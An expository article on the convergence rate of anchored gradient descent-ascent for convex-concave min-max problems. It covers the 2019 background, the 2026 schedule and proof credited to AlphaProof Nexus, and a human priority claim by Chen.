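# AlphaProof Nexus's result in optimization theory: a faster guarantee for anchored gradient descent-ascent

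## What was announced, and the min-max problem behind it

Anchored gradient descent-ascent (anchored GDA) is an algorithm for min-max problems, in which one side picks x to make a function L(x, y) small while the other picks y to make it large. In 2026 AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system in which language models search for computer-checked proofs, found a new schedule for this algorithm. The schedule sets how far to move along the gradient at each step t and how strongly to pull back towards the starting point. The system also proved that under this schedule the squared length of the gradient falls at least as fast as a constant divided by t, on every smooth problem that is convex in x, concave in y and has a solution.

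### The announcement

Google DeepMind's researchers first posted the proof, in ordinary mathematical prose, as a preprint on 4 April 2026. On 21 May, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) described AlphaProof Nexus itself in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* and reported the optimization result as one of its uses. By then, two other researchers, Yang Cai and Weiqiang Zheng, had already extended the result. The peer-reviewed version of the May paper appeared in *Science* on 8 October. Some October coverage, such as ABC Color's *AlphaProof Nexus* (2026), presented the system as that week's news, although the optimization proof was six months old.

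Tsoukalas and colleagues describe the same theorem in two ways. They write in the introduction that the system "improved an open bound in convex optimization", and later that it "resolved an open question" by proving an "exact" O(1/t) convergence rate. "Exact" means that the exponent of t is one, whereas the best earlier bound for this algorithm, from 2019, had an exponent somewhat below one. It does not mean that 1/t is the best rate any algorithm can achieve.

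The same paper reports that the system solved nine of 353 open problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős, proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences, and settled questions in algebraic geometry and graph theory.

Mathematicians gave the results a friendly but measured reception. For the October publication, the Science Media Center Germany collected expert comments in *KI in der Mathematik* (Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus, 2026). Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich judged there that some of the solutions were real progress on small questions that people had tried and failed to solve. Schmitt, who is not a specialist in the fields concerned, thought the results much less significant than the proofs OpenAI and Anthropic published later in the year. He praised the release of the proofs in two forms, one for human readers and one for a computer, and noted that outsiders cannot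 use AlphaProof Nexus itself.

The computer-readable form is in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which definitions, theorems and proofs are all code. A Lean proof is a sequence of small steps called tactics. The compiler runs through them and keeps a list of what remains to be proved; the proof is correct if the list is empty at the end. A writer can type "sorry" in place of a step they can't yet prove, and the compiler will accept it provisionally, so a finished proof is one that compiles with no "sorry" left in it. Readers then don't need to trust whoever or whatever wrote the argument, but they still need to read the statement at the top of the file, because Lean checks the theorem as typed, which may differ from the one intended. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran into this with two of the Erdős problems. The Lean files used the wrong notion of the density of a set of integers,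 and the system found proofs for that version. The team then amended the statements, and the system solved the amended versions too. To know what Lean has certified about anchored GDA, a reader therefore needs to understand the statement, which requires some definitions.

### Min-max problems and saddle points

A min-max problem asks for

min over x, max over y, of L(x, y),

where x and y may each be a long list of numbers. One can read it as a game in which the y-player receives L(x, y) and the x-player pays it. A solution is a saddle point, a pair z* = (x*, y*) from which neither player can improve alone:

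L(x*, y) ≤ L(x*, y*) ≤ L(x, y*) for all x and y.

Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, list game theory, constrained optimization, robust control and adversarial machine learning among the applications of min-max problems. Constrained optimization is perhaps the clearest example. To minimize f(x) subject to the linear equations Ax = b, one can introduce a vector y with one multiplier per equation and look for a saddle point of f(x) + y·(Ax − b). If x violates an equation, the y-player can increase y·(Ax − b) without limit, so the equations must hold at any saddle point.

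The best-known example in machine learning is the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces samples, such as images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Here x holds the generator's weights and y holds the discriminator's. Robust training has the same form, where x holds a model's weights and y is a small disturbance of its inputs that an adversary picks to make the model fail.

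The theorem about anchored GDA requires L to be convex-concave: convex in x when y is fixed (a straight line between two points of its graph never runs below the graph) and concave in y when x is fixed (the line never runs above the graph). The pricing problem above meets this condition if the cost f is convex, but problems involving neural networks generally do not. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, point out that the standard GAN objectives are non-convex and that the game may not have an equilibrium. So the guarantee does not apply directly to GANs, although they are one reason people care about min-max algorithms.

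Convexity and concavity make saddle points easy to recognize. A convex function has a minimum wherever its gradient is zero, and a concave function has a maximum there. A pair (x*, y*) at which both gradients of L vanish is therefore a saddle point, and in the smooth case without constraints every saddle point is of this kind. It helps to put the two gradients into one object. Write z = (x, y) and define the gradient operator

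G(z) = (gradient of L in x, minus gradient of L in y).

The minus sign is there because y is chosen to maximize L. Solving the min-max problem means finding a point z* with G(z*) = 0. Some convex-concave functions have no such point. For example, L(x, y) = x has gradient 1 in x everywhere, so the x-player can always lower L further by decreasing x. Guarantees like the one discussed here do not cover such functions.

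Proofs in this area mostly forget about L and use two properties of G. The first is that G is monotone, which means that for any two points z and w

⟨G(z) − G(w), z − w⟩ ≥ 0,

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. This follows from convexity and concavity in a few lines. Take z = (x, y) and w = (x', y'). A convex function lies above its tangents, so the tangents in x at z and at w give lower bounds for L(x', y) and L(x, y'). A concave function lies below its tangents, so the tangents in y at the same two points give upper bounds for the same two values. Add the two lower bounds, add the two upper bounds, and compare the sums. The values of L cancel, and what remains is the inequality above.

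Setting w = z* in that inequality gives ⟨G(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ 0, since G(z*) = 0. The direction −G(z) therefore makes an angle of at most 90 degrees with the direction towards the saddle point. A step along −G(z) never points away from the saddle point, but it can be exactly perpendicular to the direction towards it.

The second property limits how fast G can change. G is Lipschitz with constant K if G(z) and G(w) never differ by more than K times the distance between z and w. "Smooth" in the theorem means that some such K exists. If K is large, the gradient can change a lot over a short distance, so the algorithm has to take correspondingly small steps.

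### What a rate of O(1/t) means

The theorem measures an algorithm's progress by the squared gradient norm, ‖G(z_t)‖², where z_t is the point after t steps. This quantity is zero exactly at the saddle points, and a user can compute it without knowing where they are. A small value means that the slope is small for both players near the current point, which on a very flat function can be true far from any saddle point. For example, the only saddle point of L(x, y) = 0.001·xy is the origin, but the squared gradient norm at distance 1 from the origin is just one millionth.

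A rate of O(1/t) means that there is a constant C, independent of t, with

‖G(z_t)‖² ≤ C/t for every t ≥ 1.

Under such a bound, taking ten times as many steps cuts the bound on the squared gradient norm to a tenth, for example from 0.01 after 100 steps to 0.001 after 1,000. The bound on the gradient norm itself falls only by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many steps. The exponent matters more as t grows. With 1/t^0.9 in place of 1/t, ten times as many steps reduce the bound by a factor of about 7.9 instead of 10, and a million times as many reduce it by a factor of about 250,000 instead of a million.

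The bound is a worst case over a class of problems, and the algorithm may do much better on a particular one. The constant C may depend on K and on how far from a saddle point the algorithm starts, so two methods with the same rate can differ a good deal in practice.

### Why the obvious algorithm fails

For ordinary minimization the standard method is gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step downhill. The natural version for two players is gradient descent-ascent (GDA): x steps down its gradient while y steps up its own, both at the same time. In terms of G this is

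z_{t+1} = z_t − α_t G(z_t),

where α_t is the step size.

GDA fails on one of the simplest min-max problems, L(x, y) = xy, where x and y are single numbers. L is linear in each variable when the other is fixed, so it is both convex and concave in each. Its gradient operator is G(x, y) = (y, −x), with K = 1, and its only saddle point is the origin. Monotonicity allows G to be perpendicular to the line from the origin, and here it is perpendicular at every point, because x·y + y·(−x) = 0.

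From (1, 0), with a fixed step size α, the first step leads to (1, α) and the second to (1 − α², 2α). The distances from the origin are 1, then √(1 + α²), then 1 + α². Each step is perpendicular to the line from the origin, so by Pythagoras' theorem it multiplies the distance by √(1 + α²). The points spiral outwards around the saddle point. With α = 0.1, a full turn takes about 63 steps, and the distance is 1.64 after 100 steps and about 145 after 1,000. On this problem the gradient norm equals the distance, so it grows at the same rate.

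With smaller steps, the point still spirals outwards, but more slowly. With α = 0.01, the distance grows to only 1.05 after a thousand steps. Shrinking the steps over time does not help either. If α_t = 1/t, the distance levels off at about 1.92, and the point keeps circling at that radius, ever more slowly. Shugart and Altschuler show that GDA fails to converge on any bilinear problem (the many-variable version of xy) if its step sizes are non-negative, or equal for x and y, or constant over time.

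One old remedy is to let the algorithm circle and report the average of all the points it has visited, since the average of points on a circle is near the centre. An average-iterate guarantee applies to this average, while a last-iterate guarantee applies to the algorithm's current point. Averaging works only if the points stay bounded. Gidel and colleagues analysed two ways of updating the players for xy. If the players move in turn, so that y responds to the updated x, the points stay bounded but don't converge, while their average converges to the saddle point. If both move at once, as in GDA proper, the points spiral outward so fast that their average diverges too.

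In a convex-concave problem, the average of many decent points is a decent point, but averaging the weights of neural networks taken at different moments in their training may not produce a working network. Shugart and Altschuler call such averages "nonsensical models" in the case of GANs. An intermediate kind of guarantee covers the best point so far. It is weaker than a last-iterate guarantee because the algorithm can move to worse points afterward, and the user has to keep track of which point was best. The theorem about anchored GDA gives a last-iterate guarantee, since it bounds the gradient at the current point for every t.

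Plain GDA can converge if some of its steps go backwards. In Shugart and Altschuler's schedule, x steps forwards while y steps backwards, and then they swap. On xy, starting from (1, 0) with steps of size 0.1, the first move leads to (1, −0.1) and the second to (0.99, 0). The first move takes the point further from the origin, but the two together bring it closer. For convex-concave problems in general, Shugart and Altschuler need a randomized variant of this schedule, and their guarantee is for the best iterate.

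Most researchers have changed the algorithm instead of the signs. The extragradient method, which dates from 1976, takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, then uses that gradient to step from the original point. On xy with a step size of 0.1, Gidel and colleagues' formula shows the squared distance to the solution shrinking by about 1 percent per step, whereas under GDA it grows by 1 percent. But the method needs two gradient computations per step, and for a large model these make up most of the computation. Anchoring needs only one, because it keeps the GDA step as it is and adds a pull towards the starting point z_0.

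## Anchoring, and the question left open in 2019

Each step of anchored GDA is

z_{t+1} = z_t − α_t G(z_t) + β_t (z_0 − z_t),

where the anchor weight β_t lies between 0 and 1. With β_t = 0 this is plain GDA. With β_t = 0.01 the point also moves a hundredth of the way back towards z_0. The starting point has no special merit as an anchor, and any other point would do as long as it stays the same throughout.

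### What the pull does

On L = xy, the pull can stop the outward spiral. If the starting point is (1, 0) and α = 0.1 and β = 0.01 stay fixed, the points spiral inwards, but they converge to (0.0099, 0.099) instead of the saddle point at the origin. The gradient step and the pull cancel at (0.0099, 0.099).

A weaker pull puts the resting point closer to the saddle point. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the resting point would be 0.01 from the saddle point, but a pull that weak can't stop the spiral. For this α, the anchor weight β has to exceed about 0.005, which leaves the resting point at least about 0.05 away. Getting closer requires smaller steps as well as a weaker pull, so both have to shrink as the algorithm runs. The spiral returns if the anchor weight shrinks too fast relative to the steps, while shrinking it too slowly means the resting point takes a long time to approach the saddle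 point.

The pull also has an interpretation as a change to the problem. Put λ = β_t/α_t. The update above is then a plain GDA step on the function

L(x, y) + (λ/2)‖x − x_0‖² − (λ/2)‖y − y_0‖²,

in which both players pay for moving away from the start. Its gradient operator is G(z) + λ(z − z_0). For any two points, the inner product in the definition of monotonicity is now at least λ times their squared distance, where before it was only known not to be negative. Mathematicians call this strong monotonicity, and *Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method* (2026) describes the anchor's contribution as "artificial strong monotonicity". The modified operator has exactly one zero, which is the resting point. As λ goes to 0, the resting point moves to the saddle point nearest to z_0.

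Tikhonov regularization is an old technique that adds a quadratic penalty to make a problem better behaved, then slowly removes the penalty. Chen (2026) derives anchored GDA and several related methods from this technique in *A Unifying View of Anchoring via Operator-Side Tikhonov Regularization*.

### Halpern's iteration

The pull towards a fixed anchor goes back to Halpern's *Fixed points of nonexpanding maps* (1967), which concerns a different problem, finding a fixed point of a nonexpansive map. A fixed point of a map T is a point z with T(z) = z, and T is nonexpansive if it never increases the distance between two points. Applying such a map repeatedly need not lead to a fixed point. For example, a quarter turn about the origin preserves all distances and fixes only the origin, but repeating it takes (1, 0) around the same four points forever.

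Halpern's iteration mixes a little of the starting point into every application of T:

z_{k+1} = (1 − δ_k) T(z_k) + δ_k z_0,

with weights δ_k that go to 0. The factor 1 − δ_k turns the nonexpansive map into one that strictly shrinks distances. For the quarter turn with δ_k = 2/(k + 2), the iteration goes from (1, 0) to (2/3, 1/3) in two steps and to (1/9, 1/9) in eight. Chen gives a short proof that with these weights the distance between z_k and T(z_k) is at most 8/(k + 1) times the distance from the start to a fixed point, for every nonexpansive T that has one. The bound itself is older: Shoham Sabach and Shimrit Shtern published an explicit rate of this order in 2017, fifty years after Halpern's paper.

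Halpern's guarantee requires T to be nonexpansive. A small enough gradient step on a smooth convex function is nonexpansive, but in a min-max problem a GDA step, T(z) = z − αG(z), may not be. On xy, for example, it increases distances, so the guarantee does not apply. The standard fix is to let T(z) be the solution w of w + αG(w) = z. That map is nonexpansive for every monotone G, but the algorithm then has to solve an equation at each step. Anchored GDA avoids this by combining the ordinary GDA step with Halpern's pull toward the anchor. Because that step may not be nonexpansive, the method needs a new proof.

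### The theorem of 2019

Ryu, Yuan and Yin (2019), in *ODE Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Optimism and Anchoring*, introduced the algorithm under the name anchored simultaneous gradient descent. They credit Halpern's method as an inspiration, together with the James–Stein estimator in statistics, which shrinks estimates towards a chosen point. They wanted to understand the training of GANs, which is why they studied the last iterate. The paper also has a theorem for noisy gradients, but the one that matters here assumes exact gradients. Its schedule is

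α_t = (1 − p)/(t + 1)^p and β_t = (1 − p)γ/(t + 1),

where γ ≥ 2 and p is strictly between 1/2 and 1. If L is convex-concave and smooth and has a saddle point, then

‖G(z_t)‖² = O(1/t^(2−2p)).

With p = 0.75 the exponent is 0.5, with p = 0.55 it is 0.9, and with p = 0.51 it is 0.98. The theorem allows any exponent below one, but not one itself. Ryu and colleagues describe it as the first to come close to O(1/t) for a last iterate, and they knew of no proof that the last iterate of the extragradient method achieves that rate.

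They found the schedule by studying a continuous version of the algorithm, in which the point moves smoothly instead of in steps. Write s for time, to keep it apart from the step count t. The motion follows the differential equation

dz/ds = −G(z) + (γ/s)(z_0 − z), with γ ≥ 1.

Let v = dz/ds be the velocity and g = G(z(s)) the gradient along the path. Differentiating the equation and taking the inner product with v gives

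d/ds (½‖v‖²) = −⟨v, dg/ds⟩ − (γ/s)‖v‖² + (γ/s²)⟨z − z_0, v⟩.

Monotonicity, applied to two neighbouring points on the path, makes ⟨v, dg/ds⟩ non-negative, so that term can go. Multiplying what is left by s² and using γ ≥ 1 yields

d/ds (½s²‖v‖²) ≤ d/ds (½γ‖z − z_0‖²).

Both quantities in brackets are zero at the start, hence s²‖v‖² ≤ γ‖z − z_0‖² at all later times. The differential equation also says that sv = −sg + γ(z_0 − z). Substituting this and expanding the square gives

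s²‖g‖² − 2γs⟨g, z_0 − z⟩ + γ²‖z − z_0‖² ≤ γ‖z − z_0‖².

Since γ² ≥ γ, the last term on the left is at least as large as the right-hand side, and therefore ‖g‖² ≤ (2γ/s)⟨g, z_0 − z⟩. Monotonicity allows one to replace z by the saddle point z* in that inner product, which can only make it larger. The inner product is then at most ‖g‖·‖z_0 − z*‖, and dividing by ‖g‖ and squaring leaves

‖G(z(s))‖² ≤ 4γ²‖z_0 − z*‖²/s².

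So the continuous version has the rate O(1/s²), and K does not appear in the bound. Ryu and colleagues offer this as a guide rather than a rigorous theorem, because they do not address whether the equation has a unique solution.

The exponent 2 − 2p comes from converting continuous time s into steps. Step t advances s by its step size α_t, and adding up the step sizes (1 − p)/(j + 1)^p over the first t steps gives about t^(1−p). A rate of 1/s² in time is therefore a rate of 1/t^(2−2p) in steps. The anchor weight is the step size, about (1 − p)/t^p, times the strength of the pull, γ/t^(1−p), which gives (1 − p)γ/t. A smaller p makes time advance faster, and if p could go down to 0, the discrete algorithm would match the 1/t² rate of the continuous one.

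It can't, because a step in a straight line only approximates a curved path. On xy without an anchor, the continuous motion stays on a circle, while each discrete step moves slightly off it. According to Ryu and colleagues, such errors accumulate and prevent a rate better than O(1/t). They add that "this is not an artifact of the proof", since the algorithm diverged in simple tests on bilinear problems when p was below 1/2.

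### Why one half is the border

A calculation on L = Kxy reproduces these tests and also covers p = 1/2. Here G(x, y) = K(y, −x), and K is the Lipschitz constant. Let the schedule be α_t = a/t^p and β_t = b/t, and ignore for the moment that the resting point moves. The pull multiplies the distance from the resting point by 1 − β_t, and the gradient step adds a perpendicular piece of relative length Kα_t. By Pythagoras' theorem, one step multiplies the squared distance by

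(1 − β_t)² + K²α_t² ≈ 1 − 2b/t + K²a²/t^(2p).

The anchor reduces the squared distance through the term 2b/t, and the step increases it through the term K²a²/t^(2p). If p is above 1/2, the step's term shrinks faster than 1/t, so the anchor's term is eventually larger whatever the constants are. If p is below 1/2, the step's term shrinks more slowly, and the points eventually diverge. At p = 1/2 both terms are proportional to 1/t, so the outcome depends on the constants. The squared distance then changes roughly like t^(−c) with c = 2b − K²a², so the algorithm converges only if 2b exceeds K²a².

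The proof by Ryu and colleagues has the same two terms in the step showing that the points stay bounded. They need p > 1/2 there so that the second term becomes negligible.

Reaching the resting point is only half the task, because the gradient there is not zero. At rest the step and the pull cancel, which means G(z) = (β_t/α_t)(z_0 − z). On any convex-concave problem, as Chen shows, the resting point is no further from z_0 than a saddle point is. The squared gradient norm at the resting point is thus at most

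(b/a)²‖z_0 − z*‖²/t^(2−2p),

with the same exponent as in the theorem. Lowering p brings the resting point in faster, and stability forbids going below 1/2, where the exponent is one. To get the full rate of 1/t at p = 1/2, the distance from the resting point must shrink quickly enough too, which on this problem requires c to be at least 1.

Changing the power q in an anchor weight β_t that decays like 1/t^q does not improve the rate. If q is above 1, the pulls have a finite sum, so the algorithm never fully eliminates its earlier error. If q is below 1, stability requires p to be at least q/2, and the squared gradient norm then falls no faster than 1/t^q. Therefore 1/t is the best possible rate on this problem among schedules built from powers of t.

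Setting p = 1/2 in the 2019 formula does not give a general guarantee. With γ = 2, the formula becomes α_t = 1/(2√(t + 1)) and β_t = 1/(t + 1), so a = 1/2 and b = 1. For K = 1, c is 1.75 and the algorithm converges at the rate 1/t. For K = 4, K²a² = 4 exceeds 2b = 2. Each step then multiplies the squared distance by exactly (1 + 1/(t + 1))², and the algorithm diverges. From (1, 0), the distance to the saddle point grows by about 0.95 per step, to roughly 950 after 1,000 steps.

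The problem arises because the formula does not include K. This also affects values of p just above 1/2, where the theorem does hold. For K = 4 and γ = 2, the anchor begins to outweigh the step after about 360 iterations if p = 0.55, and after about 400 trillion if p = 0.51. The theorem's O(·) bound does not show this delay. Someone who knows K can avoid it by running the algorithm on L/K, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. The schedule that AlphaProof Nexus found in 2026 likewise has p = 1/2 and a step size proportional to 1/K.

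### Whether anyone had asked, or answered

Ryu and colleagues left the case p = 1/2 open but did not pose it as a problem. Their theorem excludes it, their remark about divergence concerns p < 1/2, and their suggestions for future work cover other topics, such as constrained problems. Surina, Suggala and colleagues (2026) pose the question explicitly in *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent*, the preprint that announced the answer. They ask whether anchored GDA can achieve O(1/t) or is fundamentally slower, for instance by a power of log t. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Anchored Gradient Descent*, also write that the 2019 paper left the rate open.

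Neither preprint mentions a failed attempt to settle the question. "Open since 2019" describes a gap in a theorem and does not imply that many people had tried to close it. One likely reason it got little attention is that by 2021 Ryu and another co-author had a faster anchored method, although it needed two gradients per step.

The calculation on Kxy also suggests that the gap was not very hard to close. For every monotone G with Lipschitz constant K, one step with given weights multiplies the squared distance between two points by at most (1 − β_t)² + K²α_t². Expanding the square gives this sum plus a cross term, which is never positive because G is monotone. Weights that are stable on Kxy are therefore stable on all these problems. A proof must still account for how the resting point moves as the weights shrink.

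Chen's paper, from May 2026, contains such a proof. Its schedule is α_t = 1/(K√(t + 4)) and β_t = 4/(t + 4), which is the AlphaProof Nexus schedule with the free parameter γ set to 4. One step shrinks distances by a factor of at most 1 − β_t/2, or about 1 − 2/t. The change of weights between steps adds an error of order 1/t², small enough for the shrinking to absorb. The result is

‖G(z_t)‖² ≤ 576 K²‖z_0 − z*‖²/(t + 3).

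Chen states in a footnote that this theorem first appeared in the author's 2025 doctoral dissertation at Berkeley, and that Surina and colleagues later discovered it independently. If that is right, a human had answered the question before AlphaProof Nexus did. The claim to priority rests on Chen's own account. Surina and colleagues present the problem as open in their preprint and do not cite the dissertation.

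An earlier proof could also exist in older literature. Felix Browder applied regularization to monotone problems in the 1960s. From about 2010, several papers on variational inequalities (a generalization of min-max problems) and on equilibria of games studied gradient steps with a fading quadratic penalty, often centred on a fixed anchor or on the origin. Such a step is very close to anchored GDA, so the idea behind the algorithm predates 2019, although the O(1/t) rate apparently does not. Chen surveys this work without attributing the rate to any of it, and describes the new bound as the first of its kind for a method that uses neither the extragradient method's trial step nor gradients from earlier steps.

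## The new schedule and the proof that it works

In April 2026, Surina and colleagues published a theorem that keeps the 2019 update rule and changes only the schedule. The proof is short and uses only inner products, the triangle inequality and induction.

### The theorem and the schedule

The theorem assumes that the gradient operator G is monotone and Lipschitz with constant K, and that at least one saddle point z* exists.

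Fix a number γ ≥ 2 and run anchored GDA with

α_t = 1/(K√(t + γ)) and β_t = γ/(t + γ).

Then for every t ≥ 1

‖G(z_t)‖² ≤ C/t, where C = K²(E + γD)².

D and E are bounds on the algorithm's movement. D = (√12 + 1)‖z_0 − z*‖ is a distance from the start that the algorithm never exceeds, and E/(t + γ) is an upper bound on the length of the move from z_t to z_{t+1}. Surina and colleagues set E to the larger of 20γD and (1 + γ)‖z_2 − z_1‖. In fact 20γD is always the larger: z_1 and z_2 both lie within D of z_0, so they are at most 2D apart, and 2(1 + γ) is less than 20γ. The constant therefore simplifies to

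C = (21γDK)² ≈ 8,788 γ²K²‖z_0 − z*‖².

If a problem has several saddle points, the theorem holds for each of them, and the nearest one gives the smallest constant.

Tsoukalas and colleagues call the method "Modified" anchored GDA in their supplement, but it differs from the 2019 algorithm only in the two lines that set α_t and β_t. At p = 1/2, which the 2019 theorem excludes, the old schedule has the same powers of t as the new one. The new schedule adds a factor 1/K to the step size, drops the factor 1 − p from both lines, and replaces t + 1 with t + γ.

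The factor 1/K matters most, because it removes the dependence on K that made the old formula diverge at p = 1/2. On L = Kxy, α_t G(z_t) no longer depends on K, so the algorithm visits the same points for K = 4 as for K = 1. In the earlier calculation on Kxy, the exponent c had to be at least 1 for the full rate. It is now 2γ − 1, which is at least 3 for every K.

The shift by γ keeps the anchor weight from exceeding 1. Since 1 − β_t = t/(t + γ), one can write the update as

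z_{t+1} = (t·z_t + γ·z_0)/(t + γ) − G(z_t)/(K√(t + γ)).

The algorithm takes a weighted average of the current point, with weight t, and the starting point, with weight γ, and then subtracts the gradient step. With γ = 2, the starting point has two thirds of the weight at t = 1, a fifth at t = 8 and a fiftieth at t = 98. Without the shift, a weight such as 4/(t + 1) would begin at 4 and move the point far past the starting point.

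### Step 1: the points stay bounded

The proof first shows that the algorithm cannot run away. Fix a saddle point z* and write u = z_t − z*, v = z_0 − z* and g = G(z_t). The update rule gives

z_{t+1} − z* = w − α_t g, where w = (1 − β_t)u + β_t v.

Squaring the length of both sides yields

‖z_{t+1} − z*‖² = ‖w‖² − 2α_t(1 − β_t)⟨u, g⟩ − 2α_tβ_t⟨v, g⟩ + α_t²‖g‖².

Monotonicity makes ⟨u, g⟩ non-negative, so dropping that term can only make the right-hand side larger. The product ⟨v, g⟩ can have either sign, because the direction from the saddle point to the start has no fixed relation to the current gradient. To control it, note that ‖2β_t v + α_t g‖² cannot be negative. Expanding this square and rearranging gives

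−2α_tβ_t⟨v, g⟩ ≤ 2β_t²‖v‖² + ½α_t²‖g‖².

Two more estimates finish the calculation. The vector w is a weighted average of u and v, so ‖w‖² is at most (1 − β_t)‖u‖² + β_t‖v‖². And since G(z*) = 0, the Lipschitz property gives ‖g‖ ≤ K‖u‖. Together,

‖z_{t+1} − z*‖² ≤ (1 − β_t + 1.5α_t²K²)‖z_t − z*‖² + (β_t + 2β_t²)‖z_0 − z*‖².

Under the new schedule α_t²K² is 1/(t + γ), whatever K is. The factor in front of ‖z_t − z*‖² is then 1 − (γ − 1.5)/(t + γ), which is below 1. Each step shrinks the current squared distance a little and adds a little of the initial one, and an induction shows that the two balance. Suppose the squared distance at step t is at most 12 times the initial one. The inequality above gives the same bound at step t + 1 provided that

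18t + 18γ ≤ 11γt + 9γ².

This holds for every γ ≥ 2, since 11γ is at least 22 and 9γ² is at least 18γ. The number 12 comes from the first step. When γ = 2 and t = 0, both sides equal 36, so the induction would fail for any smaller number. For large t, any number above 4 would be enough.

The algorithm therefore never gets farther from z* than √12 (about 3.46) times its initial distance from z*. By the triangle inequality, it stays within D = (√12 + 1)‖z_0 − z*‖ of its starting point.

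### Step 2: the moves shrink like 1/t

Let d_t = z_{t+1} − z_t be the algorithm's move at step t. If the weights α and β never changed, then z_{t+1} and z_{t+2} would be the images of z_t and z_{t+1} under the same map. That map multiplies the distance between two points by at most √((1 − β)² + K²α²), so each move would be shorter than the last by at least this factor. The weights do change, so this step of the proof works out how much that weakens the bound.

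Start from the update rule at step t + 1,

d_{t+1} = −α_{t+1}G(z_{t+1}) + β_{t+1}(z_0 − z_{t+1}).

Split G(z_{t+1}) into the change G(z_{t+1}) − G(z_t) and the old value G(z_t). The update rule at step t expresses the old value as (β_t(z_0 − z_t) − d_t)/α_t. Writing z_0 − z_{t+1} as (z_0 − z_t) − d_t and collecting terms gives

d_{t+1} = A·d_t − α_{t+1}(G(z_{t+1}) − G(z_t)) + ε·(z_0 − z_t),

with

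A = α_{t+1}/α_t − β_{t+1} and ε = β_{t+1} − (α_{t+1}/α_t)β_t.

This is an identity and holds for any schedule. The coefficient ε measures the effect of changing the weights. It equals α_{t+1}(λ_{t+1} − λ_t), where λ_t = β_t/α_t is the strength of the pull relative to the gradient step. If λ_t were constant, ε would be zero and the resting point would not move. Under the new schedule, λ_t = Kγ/√(t + γ), which changes slowly. For γ = 2 and t = 98, the anchor weight is 0.02 and ε is only about −0.0001.

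Next, take the part of the identity without ε and square its length:

A²‖d_t‖² − 2Aα_{t+1}⟨G(z_{t+1}) − G(z_t), d_t⟩ + α_{t+1}²‖G(z_{t+1}) − G(z_t)‖².

Since d_t is the difference between z_{t+1} and z_t, the inner product is the one in the definition of monotonicity, so it cannot be negative. If A is also nonnegative, we can drop the cross term. Surina and colleagues use A ≥ 0 without comment, but Cai and Zheng explain why it holds. The ratio α_{t+1}/α_t is the square root of (t + γ)/(t + γ + 1), which is at least (t + γ)/(t + γ + 1) and therefore at least β_{t+1}. The Lipschitz property bounds the last term by α_{t+1}²K²‖d_t‖², so the whole expression is at most (A² + α_{t+1}²K²)‖d_t‖².

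For large r = t + γ, the factor √(A² + α_{t+1}²K²) is about 1 − γ/r. The ratio α_{t+1}/α_t is about 1 − 1/(2r), so A is about 1 − (γ + ½)/r and A² is about 1 − (2γ + 1)/r. Adding α_{t+1}²K², which is about 1/r, gives about 1 − 2γ/r, whose square root is about 1 − γ/r. The shrinking step size lowers the factor by about 1/(2r) and the gradient term raises it by the same amount, so the net contraction comes from the anchor alone.

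For γ = 2 this suggests a factor of about 1 − 2/r. The proof settles for less, because its inequality has to hold from t = 1 and not only for large t:

√(A² + α_{t+1}²K²) ≤ 1 − 1.15/(t + 1 + γ) and |ε| ≤ γ/(t + γ)².

The preprint checks these two inequalities for large t and refers to the Lean file for the rest. Cai and Zheng derive the second on paper, along with a version of the first with 9/8 in place of 1.15. At t = 98 and γ = 2, the true factor is 0.980, and the proof uses 0.989.

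Since z_0 − z_t has length at most D by Step 1, the moves satisfy

‖d_{t+1}‖ ≤ (1 − 1.15/(r + 1))‖d_t‖ + γD/r².

The aim is to show that ‖d_t‖ ≤ E/r for some constant E. Suppose this holds at step t. At the next step the bound has to come down from E/r to E/(r + 1), and a factor of 1 − 1/(r + 1) achieves precisely that, with nothing left over. The extra 0.15 lowers the bound by a further 0.15E/(r(r + 1)), and this surplus has to cover the error γD/r². Both are of order 1/r², so a large enough E makes the surplus win at every step. The condition works out as

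γD(1 + 1/r) ≤ 0.15E,

and E = 20γD satisfies it comfortably.

Any number above 1 would work in place of 1.15, with a different E. The number 1 would not work, because the product r‖d_t‖ could then grow by about γD/r at every step, and these increments add up to γD·log t. The moves would be of order (log t)/t, and the bound on the squared gradient norm would be of order (log t)²/t. The open question allowed for a logarithmic factor of this kind. A number below 1 would weaken the bound by a power of t. For example, 0.9 would give moves of order 1/t^0.9 and a squared gradient norm of order 1/t^0.8.

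### Step 3: from short moves to a small gradient

The last step solves the update rule for the gradient:

α_t G(z_t) = −d_t + β_t(z_0 − z_t).

Dividing by α_t and applying the triangle inequality gives

‖G(z_t)‖ ≤ K√(t + γ)·‖d_t‖ + (Kγ/√(t + γ))·‖z_0 − z_t‖.

By Step 2 the move d_t is no longer than E/(t + γ), and by Step 1 the distance to the start is no more than D. So

‖G(z_t)‖ ≤ K(E + γD)/√(t + γ),

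and squaring this proves the theorem, with t + γ in the denominator, which is slightly better than t.

Step 2 has to prove a stronger bound on the moves than Step 1 gives, because the last formula multiplies ‖d_t‖ by √(t + γ). Step 1 already implies that the moves shrink at least as fast as 1/√t, since α_t and β_t are both at most of that order and everything they multiply is bounded. Putting that into the formula would only show that the gradient stays bounded. A move can be short just because the step size is small, so the moves must shrink faster than the step size to show that the gradient is shrinking. When they do, the gradient step and the pull nearly cancel, so the gradient is about as small as the fading pull.

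### What carries over from 2019

The new proof differs from the 2019 one in its details, but the two have more in common than Surina and colleagues suggest. They write that the 2019 guarantees came from modelling the algorithm as a differential equation, whereas their own proof "departs from the continuous-time analysis" by working with the discrete steps. Tsoukalas and colleagues repeat the contrast.

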